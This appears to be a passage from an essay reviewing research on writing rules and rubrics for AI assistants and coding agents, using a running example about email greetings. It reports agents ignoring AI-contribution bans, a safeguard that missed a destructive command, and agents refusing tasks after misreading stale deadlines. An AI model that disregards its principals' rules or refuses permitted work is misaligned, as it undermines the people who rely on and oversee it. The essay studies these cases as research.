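A list that predicts someone's choices may not contain their reasons. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists may fit the same data equally well, and that any short list leaves things out. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* gives an example in which two models each derived a list from PRISM, a collection of choices between chatbot answers by people from many backgrounds. The first list predicted 65.7% of held-out choices and favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern, considered personal relationships and stayed in character. The second predicted 66.0% and favoured answers that invited further discussion, gave detailed cleaning steps and offered practical advice on cash flow.

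One reason this can happen is that good qualities tend to occur together. An answer that shows understanding is often also more detailed, so a principle favouring understanding and one favouring detail will pick many of the same answers. Another reason is that some of these principles rarely apply. Half of those in the first list were relevant to at most 2.3% of the comparisons. When no principle settles a comparison, the model reading the list has to use its own judgement, and any correct choice it makes is still attributed to the list.

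The same study measured how much the choice of answer depends on the reader who applies the principles. In one condition, a language model read the whole list of principles and chose an answer. In another, each principle in the same list counted as one vote, and the majority won. Across three datasets and six models, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of choices. When two models both thought a principle applied, they disagreed about which answer it favoured in more than a quarter of cases. Some of this disagreement was inconsistency within models, since a single model disagreed with itself about a fifth of the time.

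This is a serious limitation for someone trying to find out why they dislike an answer, because when two lists are equally accurate, their scores can't show which one describes the person's taste. As with the complaint about the pizzeria, the person could only find out from new cases where the lists predict different judgments.

### Rubrics made from preferences

More recent work derives rubrics in other ways, but longer rubrics don't seem to predict people's choices much better. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four collections of human choices. Each method that learned from choices used 1,000 comparisons, and the researchers tested all the rubrics on 3,000 others. The average length ranged from about 3 criteria to 26, but all the rubrics led to between 65% and 69% agreement with people.

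A model wrote one of the rubrics from a description of the task, without seeing anyone's choices. Its roughly four criteria reached 68.2%, close to the best result of 68.7%. Inverse Constitutional AI, with about three principles, reached 67.5%. For general preferences like these, a model can apparently guess the useful criteria.

The lowest score, 65.0%, came from the first version of Roy and colleagues' own method. It favoured criteria on which answers often differed, without checking which of those answers people preferred. For example, two answers usually differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. When the researchers kept only criteria that tended to favour the answers people preferred, agreement rose to 68.6%. Even then, the smallest of their three judges did worse with this rubric than with none.

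The 69% figure doesn't set a limit on how much of a preference words can capture. The choices came from many people, who presumably disagreed with one another, and the study has no equivalent of Spangher and colleagues' full model to show how much of the rest was predictable.

It may also be a mistake to look for a single list that suits everyone and every request. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on human preferences to write a new rubric for each research question, with 13 criteria on average. A rubric for one question can be much more specific than a general rule. But the knowledge of what matters in the next question is then stored in the trained model rather than written down.

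*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) instead derives criteria from one user's history. It assumes that a genuine preference should stay stable, so it checks each proposed criterion against every example in a varied sample of that history and filters out those that only reflect a particular task. If Maya's history included even one condolence letter, this check should reject "be informal". It might also reject a good rule that applies only to condolences, unless it can tell an email that breaks the rule from one the rule doesn't apply to.

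## Why a rule written from one case fails on others

Maya's assistant drafts a two-line note to Tom that begins "Dear Tom, I hope this finds you well". She deletes the greeting because it wastes Tom's time. She can put that reason into words, she had it before she saw the draft, and it takes seconds to type, so none of the three explanations applies to her. She still has to decide which other emails the reason covers, and being right about this note doesn't settle that.

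The note has at least five features that might matter. It is short, it is about a meeting, it starts a new thread, it goes to a colleague, and Maya writes to that colleague often. She could make her rule depend on any combination of these features or on none of them, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible scopes. They range from "every email" to "only emails with all five features", and a rule with any of these scopes would fix the note to Tom.

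A second case narrows the choice. Suppose Maya remembers a letter to a new client that was also short, about a meeting, and the first in its thread, but that needed a greeting. This excludes every scope built only from those three shared features. There are $2^3 = 8$ such scopes, including "every email", so 24 remain.

### A hundred drafts

Over the next month, the assistant writes 100 emails for Maya: 60 notes to colleagues and 40 letters to people outside the company. If her rule is "Leave out the greeting", it improves the 60 notes and spoils the 40 letters. If a spoiled letter does as much harm as an improved note does good, the rule still leaves her with a net gain equal to 20 improved notes. If it does more than one and a half times as much harm (60/40), she would be better off with no rule, and an abrupt letter to a client could easily do that much harm.

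"Leave out the greeting in notes to colleagues" improves the same 60 notes and makes nothing worse. It is only four words longer, but to add those words Maya had to foresee that the assistant would also write to outsiders, who would mind a missing greeting. She also had to see that the greeting should depend on where the reader works, not on the length of the message, and trust the assistant to identify her colleagues.

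How much it would help to check some results depends on how common the exceptions are. If Maya read five of the 100 drafts at random, she would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one spoiled letter. If only four of the 100 were letters to outsiders, the chance would fall to 19%. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, many people concluded from a single trial that an instruction worked. People who do this probably try the instruction on a case much like the one that prompted it.

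The model also has to apply the condition. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of a rule telling coding agents to put a marker in every Python function they added or changed. They placed the rule in the instruction files of 86 programming tasks and counted a session as a success only if the agent marked every such function.

| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add…" | "Never add… without" |
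|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 77% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 49% | 36% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing. Their result is evidence against the word "if", but not against limiting a rule's scope, because all four versions cover the same cases. The direct order, too, applies only to "every Python function you add or modify". Maya could limit her rule without an "if" by writing "Leave out the greeting in every note to a colleague". Even with an "if", she would probably do better than with no condition. At Opus 5's rates, the unconditional rule would improve about 47 notes and spoil 31 letters, while the "if" version would improve 38 or 39 notes and spoil none. The experiment used one trivial rule and one sentence per style, so the exact rates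 may not carry over to emails.

### Too vague or too narrow

Users of ConstitutionMaker wrote rules that were too vague, too narrow or in conflict with one another. A vague rule leaves some of what the writer wanted unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, then checked the answers against the task's full list.

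In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for format requirements and 23% for conditional ones, so the exceptions Maya forgets to mention are the kind a model is least likely to fill in. When developers updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that people could skim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones presumably meet more unstated requirements, but people can't easily tell which ones a model will still meet after its next update.

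People also write rules for things the model would have done anyway. Yang and colleagues took requirements from existing prompts and found that models guessed 65% of them when the prompt didn't state them. A rule like this will seem to work even if it has no effect.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to distinguish models following a rule from models doing what they would have done anyway. They gave 12 models programming tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and identified the rules that went against the models' defaults, partly by running tasks without the rule. The models followed 72% to 86% of all the rules they could be scored on, but only 66% to 79% of those that opposed their defaults, and every model did worse on these. So the rules people most need to write are the ones models follow least reliably. Another model did most of the scoring, and model judges can be too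 lenient. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a test in which a judge model found that 66% of answers followed all ten instructions, while a program found only 21%.

Rules become too narrow when the writer fixes only the fault in front of them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a log of 118 mistakes by AI agents that managed one person's job search, language study and paperwork. The most common problem was outdated documentation. A new automatic check would stop one form, such as a wrong file count, but within one to nine days another would appear, such as a reference to a program that no longer existed. After three weeks of adding checks, two full audits on the same day found 38 more outdated statements.

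One safeguard in this system was both too narrow and too broad. It was meant to block a command that destroys unsaved work, but it missed the command when other options came before it. It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. The safeguard was a program that matched text, whereas a language model given the same rule in English would probably have distinguished running a command from quoting one.

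Models can still apply a sensible written rule in a situation its author never imagined. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had told the agents to stop and ask before doing inessential technical work when a deadline was close. A later test replayed old tasks on copies of the old files. In 7 of 30 runs, the agent compared the old deadlines with the current date, decided they were imminent and declined to work, which was a reasonable way to follow the rule.

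### Conflicts and crowding

Two sensible rules can also clash. "Leave out the greeting in notes to colleagues" and "Always address people by name" are each fine alone, but they conflict in the first line of a note to a colleague named Tom. With $n$ rules, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might conflict, so five rules make 10 pairs and ten rules make 45. A fortieth rule adds 39 new pairs, and its author would have to remember all the other rules to check them. If each pair had a 1% chance of clashing in some situation, a list of ten rules would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a conflict, and a list of 40 would contain nearly eight conflicts on average.

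Conflicts occur in practice. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study of instruction files for coding agents that lists conflicting instructions among six recurring defects. The effect on any one rule may be hard to see, though. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a contradictory instruction in a second file did not detectably reduce how often an agent followed a simple rule in the main file. But an agent that obeys one of two contradictory rules still breaks the other. Which rule it follows can depend on where each is stored. When Huang and colleagues tested conflicting rules, those in system prompts, project files and users' messages tended to prevail over those in descriptions of tools and skills.

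Adding rules to a prompt can make a model follow each one less often, even when the rules don't conflict. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85%. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often without any obvious conflict, including one to use analogies and examples.

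Several researchers have tested models with many more instructions. Kutomanov describes a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to use or avoid, the number of paragraphs and the closing sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. No other model did so in more than 2% of its essays with 80 rules.

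An essay fails if it breaks even one of 80 rules, so some decline is expected as rules are added. If 40 rules were four independent sets of ten, Sonnet 5 should have obeyed them all in $0.94^4$, or about 78%, of essays. It did so in only 24%, so adding rules must have made each of them harder to follow. The rules probably also interfered with one another, because all the required words had to fit within the same word limit.

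None of this establishes a maximum number of rules for current models, which may be able to follow more. The number of rules that apply to the same piece of work also matters. All of Eliav's rules applied to one essay, but most of Maya's wouldn't apply to any one email. That may be why *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* found that file length, between 25 and 500 lines, had no detectable effect on how well agents followed one simple rule.

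### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers now write standing rules for coding agents. They put the rules in a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes a project's commands and conventions and that the agent loads at the start of every session. Many of these rules start as reactions to a single fault. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% said they had changed rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

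These files mostly grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed almost 250,000 instructions in 1,867 software projects and found that the number of instructions in a file more than triples over its lifetime. The median file ends up with 39 instructions, which form 741 pairs. Developers rarely delete instructions one by one. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappear are removed in wholesale rewrites, after which the file starts growing again.

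The older a rule is, the less likely anyone is to delete it. Chakrabarti argues that people forget which fault the rule was meant to prevent, so they can't tell whether deleting it is safe. Removing one rule at a time can miss problems, because two rules may prevent the same fault, which then appears only when both are gone. Testing every combination of 39 rules would take $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, trials.

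To test whether agents follow the files, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 real instructions against changes that agents had made to code. Agents always followed 54% of the instructions when they applied, never followed 37%, and sometimes followed the rest. This split is less dramatic than it looks, since half the instructions applied to three changes or fewer. A model wrote the programs that did the checking, and about three in ten of the programs sampled implemented the instruction incorrectly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as the only acceptable answer, which is the same error of scope that people make when they write a rule from one case.

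Some rules have no effect because the agent never reads them. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents worked on projects whose rules required them to refuse certain work or hand it to a person. Without help, none did either, and they opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. Even when the researchers quoted the ban on AI contributions directly, three agents never refused and the fourth refused 10% of the time. An instruction to stop may be especially hard to follow for an agent that has just received a task.

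Added instructions don't seem to make agents much better at getting code to work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks with and without instruction files written by developers. The files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Agents did slightly worse with files they had generated themselves than with no files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable benefit for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, though with only 15 to 17 tasks it could have missed a moderate one. When agents nearly succeeded, they usually failed because of a programming mistake, not because they lacked a fact the file could have supplied.

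But those studies scored whether the code passed tests, and many project rules concern things that tests don't measure. A test of Maya's rules that counted only whether her emails reached the right person would show no benefit either. The files did change how agents worked. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used one tool 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, full runs of the tests fell from 3.7 per task to 2.4 after a warning that each took over 20 minutes.

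### Detailed rules or general aims

A writer who can't foresee every case could explain what she is trying to achieve and let the model infer the rest. AI developers face the same choice when they write principles for training. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a single principle, roughly that they should do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it quite well. For example, they stopped expressing a desire for power, which the principle didn't mention. But more detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

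Detailed principles have also helped in some respects but not others in medical conversations. Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of ‘Constitutions’ for Learning from AI Feedback*, used four sets of principles to improve how a model communicated with patients, and 215 people compared the results. The detailed sets did better on emotional qualities, but no set beat the baseline on gathering and giving information. This may be surprising, because it is easier to write a checklist for taking a medical history than for showing kindness.

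Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains what the company wants and why, and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But it argues that rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. It also worries about what training on a narrow rule teaches a model. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even to people who wouldn't benefit from it, might learn to protect itself at the expense of the person it is talking to. This last argument applies to training, not to a line on Maya's settings page.

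Maya could write an aim such as "Don't waste my colleagues' time on pleasantries, but never make anyone feel brushed off." Suppose that ten of her 60 notes to colleagues concern an illness or a dismissal and so need a greeting. The rule about notes to colleagues then improves 50 drafts and spoils 10. If the model interprets her aim correctly nine times out of ten for each kind of email, it improves 45 drafts and spoils 5, one of the sensitive notes and four letters. The net gain is 40 drafts in both cases. The aim would do better than the rule if there were more sensitive notes or if the model interpreted it more accurately. The rule would do better if there were fewer sensitive notes.

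The rule and the aim also fail differently. The rule spoils all ten sensitive notes in the same way, so Maya can recognise the pattern and add an exception, and a simple program could check whether the assistant is following the rule. The aim's five failures are scattered, and when she finds one, she can't be sure whether the model misinterpreted the aim or she stated it unclearly. She and a friend may also disagree about which drafts count as failures. An aim therefore suits someone who trusts the model's judgement more than her own ability to foresee the cases a rule must cover.

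In the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues, adding a reason to a rule made almost no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14. But they tested only cases that the rule plainly covered, where a reason has little to add. Their reason was that an audit system used the marker to find functions an agent had touched. An agent writing in JavaScript could infer that it should ask about marking its functions too, although the rule mentions only Python.

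Recording the reason for a rule can also help whoever edits it later, even if the model following the rule never sees the reason. Chakrabarti had AI models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds of revision. Without notes, they ended up with about three times as many instructions as necessary. When they recorded which failure had prompted each instruction, they had only 1.4% too many, and the instructions worked equally well. The tasks were artificial and needed only a couple of instructions each. In Chakrabarti's collection of real files, fewer than 1% of the instructions record why someone added them. If Maya had written "too stiff for Tom" beside "be informal", her assistant might still have ruined the letter to Priya, but when she came to fix the rule, she would have known which email it was for.

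## Whether questions and suggestions from a model reduce the effort, and whose rules result

If someone had asked Maya whether a condolence letter should open with "Hey", she would have said no at once. A language model might generate that question when she doesn't think of bereavement herself. Several research teams have built tools on this idea, and their users mostly report having to think less hard. But if a tool proposes the exceptions, the reasons and the wording, the rule may come more from the model than from Maya.

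### Five minutes of questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A model questions a person in ordinary language, choosing each question based on the earlier answers. It then uses the whole conversation to predict what the person would want in new cases. For example, someone who says they like articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve, and the model can ask which.

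Li and colleagues define a good method as one that makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over people:

$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \beta \cdot A(f, \hat{f}(s))$$

Here $s$ is the specification (whatever the person wrote or answered), and $C(s)$ is the time or mental effort it took. The person's own judgments are $f$, the model's predictions from the specification are $\hat{f}(s)$, and $A$ measures how much the two differ. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort matters compared with errors.

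Suppose Maya can spend one minute typing a rule that leaves 30% of her emails wrong, or five minutes answering a model's questions, which leaves 20% of the emails wrong. If she takes two minutes to fix each bad email, she spends $1 + 0.6N$ minutes on $N$ emails with the rule and $5 + 0.4N$ with the questions. Answering the questions saves her time if she sends more than 20 emails.

Li and colleagues gave every method the same five-minute limit and compared each method's predictions. GPT-4 questioned participants in one of three ways. It asked about invented cases, such as whether the person would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine"; it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy reading about health and wellness; or it asked open questions, such as what hobbies they have and why those appeal to them. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences,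 and two more groups labelled existing news articles.

Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like email addresses. Afterwards, participants judged a new set of cases. For each case, GPT-4 estimated the chance that the person would say yes, using only what that person had written or answered.

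GATE did better than people's own prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons at the end of the five minutes, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded early progress. (The paper reports ten comparisons, although three ways of asking and three topics make nine.) Six of ten is close to half, and with 19 to 31 people per group, many of the differences could be chance. Yes-or-no questions did best, beating written prompts on all three topics, though not reliably on the bread topic.

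People rated mental demand from 1 to 7, in wording taken from the NASA-TLX. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge a case or say yes or no. The comparison is weakened because each person used only one method and the rating question differed between methods. Prompt writers rated the demand of writing their answer, while the others rated the demand of interacting with the chatbot.

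GATE also doesn't require people to turn their answers into a rule or decide how far the rule extends. It ends with a transcript, and the model does that afresh for each new case. Still, a question about one case can draw out a condition that a person might not have written down. When asked about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, one participant said the theft would be fine to feed their family but not to get back at the company.

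Participants said the questions raised more new considerations about bread and email addresses than about articles, probably because the first two have more awkward exceptions. People who wrote prompts tended not to realise what they had left out. They rated how well their prompt covered their preferences about articles at 5.3 out of 7, then at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

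Li and colleagues take that contradiction as a sign that people may not clearly understand their own preferences. It could also be forgetting, like Maya's, since anyone who has emailed a university would presumably have allowed ".edu" if asked. A question helps in either case, but only if the model comes up with it. GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so the results depend on how well one 2023 model chose what to ask. A current model would probably ask better questions but also guess better from a short prompt, so the advantage of asking questions could grow or shrink.

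### Thirty-six questions for one prompt

PAWNI, a system that Sankar and colleagues tested on four people, involves much longer questioning. It searches the web for advice on the task, checks the person's request against a list of 18 elements of a good prompt, and presents multiple-choice questions about whatever is missing. Participants answered an average of 36 questions. The system then drafted a prompt, used four models to score it, and revised it. The finished prompts averaged 2,251 words, while the same people had typed an average of 538 when working alone.

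PAWNI didn't save time. Participants took 46.5 minutes on average with it, including about 37 on the questions and drafting, and 44 minutes without it. But they reported much less workload on the NASA-TLX with it.

The researchers also measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). They divided the strength of a slow wave at the front of the head by the strength of a slightly faster one further back, a ratio that tends to rise with mental load. The average ratio fell from 3.39 to 2.91. It fell in three of the four people, though by only about 1% in one of them.

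The two measures gave different results for who benefited. The people whose brain ratio fell most tended to report the smallest drops in workload (a correlation of −0.82), although with four people that could easily be chance. One participant, who was planning a university course on quantum computing, reported about half as much workload with PAWNI, but their brain ratio rose from 1.55 to 2.14. They said the questions had raised "aspects of curriculum design I would not have considered". Sankar and colleagues suggest that effort feels lighter when it is productive. That may be right, but people can also lower a rating to please the researchers, which would be hard to do with brain waves.

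Four people are too few to establish that the suggestion is right. If it is, people can rate mental demand as low while still thinking, which would be good news for tools like this.

PAWNI also changed what one participant asked for. On the first day, they had planned a trip around Europe for two people with no fixed budget. When PAWNI flagged that the stated budget couldn't cover two, they changed the plan to one traveller with a strict limit. It was useful to learn this before booking, but the final prompt no longer describes the trip they originally planned.

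Other changes would be easier to miss. PAWNI requires answers about essentials such as the goal and the constraints, but it fills in less essential elements, such as tone, if the person says nothing about them. Maya might approve a 2,000-word prompt without noticing that it specifies how friendly she sounds.

### Moving a slider

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that lets people change a draft with sliders, without describing the change or answering questions. For each request, a small language model writes 30 versions of the text. The system then finds up to three directions in which the versions differ most in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. A second model reads versions from the two ends of each direction and gives it a short name, and each direction becomes a slider. For an urgent message about a production crash, the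 sliders were named Urgency, Formality and Directness.

When the person moves the sliders, the system rewrites the draft while nudging the activations. If $h$ is the model's state at one layer, the system replaces it with

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{v}_k$$

where $\hat{v}_k$ is the direction for slider $k$ and $\alpha_k$, between −1.5 and 1.5, is the slider's position. At zero the slider has no effect.

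Sixteen people each revised five short texts with the sliders and five by typing instructions, and half of them started with the sliders. All sixteen rated mental demand lower with the sliders, with a median of 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for typing. Median effort was 2 with the sliders and 6 with typing. Each text took about 3.2 minutes with the sliders and 5.7 with typing. People felt equally successful with both methods. Because the same people rated both, this is better evidence of reduced effort than the GATE ratings.

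All sixteen also said the sliders controlled things they wanted to change, and fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But they gave these ratings after using the sliders. In a smaller comparison, eight other people saw only the names of the controls. They judged 78 of 96 names useful but only 28 both useful and unexpected, so they apparently could have come up with most of the useful ones themselves.

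Participants had said what they wanted to change before they saw any sliders, and their comments suggest that the sliders helped in different ways. One had asked for "more seriousness" and recognised Formality as "what I meant", so this person already had a criterion and needed a better word for it. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider called Dissonance, but had been unable to describe the effect and hadn't known to ask for it. The slider may have named something this person already knew tacitly, or it may have prompted a new preference.

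Less effort didn't always make people feel more in control. Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions, and they split evenly over which they would use for their own writing. One who preferred typing liked having "the freedom to explain what exactly I want". The study probably exaggerated the loss of freedom with the sliders, because the researchers had told people to rely on them in that half of the study, while the full tool also allows typed instructions.

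Sliders also don't produce a rule. The system finds new directions for every request, and "Formality" may do something different the next time, so Maya would have to adjust the letter to Priya separately. Doing so would have prevented the "Hey", but only because she would have been looking at the draft.

To write a rule, a person has to work out what matters and put it into words. With GATE or PAWNI they only have to answer questions, with a slider they only have to notice whether the text got better, and with ConstitutionMaker they only have to recognise a reason in a menu. Each of these takes less effort than writing a rule, but it also limits the person to the questions and options the model provides.

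### Defending a choice they didn't make

A suggested reason can sound right without being the person's own. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) showed how far this can go. In the study, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but for three pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

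People noticed the swap at once in 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% however noticing was counted. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found people's reasons for choosing the swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the original choice remained. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

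In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices on a separate page, which sometimes swapped in the answer they had rejected. They did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

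These people may not have cared much about their choices. Their preferences matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The second page also didn't show the original answer for comparison. Someone who strongly dislikes an email she is about to send under her own name would probably notice a swap more often.

Many people may also notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which researchers showed 64 people swapped photographs on a computer and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps even when they said nothing. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to identify the swapped pairs. By this test, people had noticed about 65% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Some had assumed they pressed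 the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

That figure depends heavily on the pictures. It was 83% for colour photographs of varied scenes but 29% for black-and-white faces, and people also wrongly picked out some faces that the researchers hadn't swapped. Grassi and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks performed in person. The findings still give good reason to doubt that people are as unaware of their own choices as the early experiments implied.

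Their results are less reassuring about the reasons people give. Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap while it was happening, but all ten later said they had noticed. Eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, even though they knew they hadn't chosen it. If Maya accepts a suggested reason for disliking a draft, she may believe it or just be going along with a reasonable-sounding question, and the tool would record the same thing either way.

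### When the suggestion comes first

Suggestions from a rule-writing tool can influence people without deceiving them, even though most tools let people reject a suggestion. One way this can happen is *anchoring*, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to whatever a person saw first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a similar effect by showing people a model's suggested labels for quotations before they chose their own. A label counted if three of five people applied it, and by that measure people's labels included 81–87% of those the model had suggested. That overlap was at least 40% higher than among people who had seen no suggestions. People also rated the suggestions as helpful.

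The suggestions may have reminded people of labels they would have endorsed anyway, so the increase isn't all undue influence. The suggestions were also labels for particular quotations, and the evidence about suggested criteria is less direct. The dietitians and teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote more similar lists after reading AI answers, but they had seen answers, not proposed criteria. ConstitutionMaker's users mostly picked a suggested reason for liking a reply but typed their own for disliking one, so people may be more open to influence when they have no particular complaint.

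The influence of a model's suggestions matters more because the suggestions are not reliably good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes an experiment on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the judging models' accuracy by 27% on average. In another experiment, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Both tests used hard cases. For everyday preferences, Roy and colleagues found in their comparison that a model could write useful criteria without seeing anyone's choices. Suggestions therefore seem safest for tastes that most people share, which Maya has the least need to write down.

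A tool could instead comment on criteria that people have written themselves. *iRULER* (2026) describes a system that evaluates a user's rubric against a second rubric, with criteria such as specificity. If Maya wrote "be informal", such a tool could flag the criterion as vague and leave her to decide what it should mean. That would preserve more of her own judgement, but she would have to do some of the work that the other tools do for her.

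### Testing a rule on the person it is for

Some users edit what these tools offer, but editing doesn't prove that they have judged it carefully. Five of the sixteen DimSteer users added a control of their own, and most checked which words each adjustment had changed. But in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), students who adapted an AI's suggestions did not score significantly higher on evaluating information than those who accepted them. The students who accepted suggestions were more satisfied with the AI's responses, averaging 4.63 compared with 4.14. They may have received better suggestions or been easier to please, so satisfaction is a poor test of whether a rule is the user's own or the model's.

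A better reply is that a rule can belong to someone who didn't write it. If a suggested rule predicts Maya's later judgments better than the one she typed, it represents her better, whoever chose the words. The studies differ in whether they tested this:

| Tool or method | What the person does | Test against the person's later judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Answers questions or judges invented cases | Yes, on new cases in the same session |
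| Lee and Kahng's moderation tool | Picks or writes reasons and edits proposed rules | Yes, on 20 new posts |
| AI-written prompts for lotteries | Makes choices | Yes, on 13 new choices |
| ConstitutionMaker | Picks or writes reasons and edits proposed rules | No, only the person's own ratings |
| PAWNI | Answers multiple-choice questions | No, only ratings and measures from the original task |
| DimSteer | Moves sliders | No, only ratings and records of use |

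The three methods tested this way mostly did better than people writing alone. Lee and Kahng's result is the most direct evidence about suggested reasons. The suggestions may not have caused it, but the instructions should have done worse if students had mostly been accepting reasons that were wrong for them.

Later judgments can mislead about whether a rule captures someone's original reasons if the tool has changed those judgments. Suppose Maya's assistant suggests that she disliked a draft because it was too long. She agrees, starts noticing length, and rejects long drafts for the rest of the week. The rule now predicts her judgments very well, but she had originally disliked the draft for being stiff. Li and colleagues checked for this influence by comparing how many people said yes to each test case after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing a prompt. They found no difference.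 This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, such as some people becoming stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient.

Maya could check by rating twenty drafts before the assistant suggests anything and another twenty a week later. A rule that predicts both sets of ratings probably describes a taste she already had. If it predicts only the second set, the suggestion may have changed what she notices, or she may have learned something about her own taste. She can't tell which from the ratings, but she could reread the first twenty drafts and decide whether she still agrees with her original ratings.
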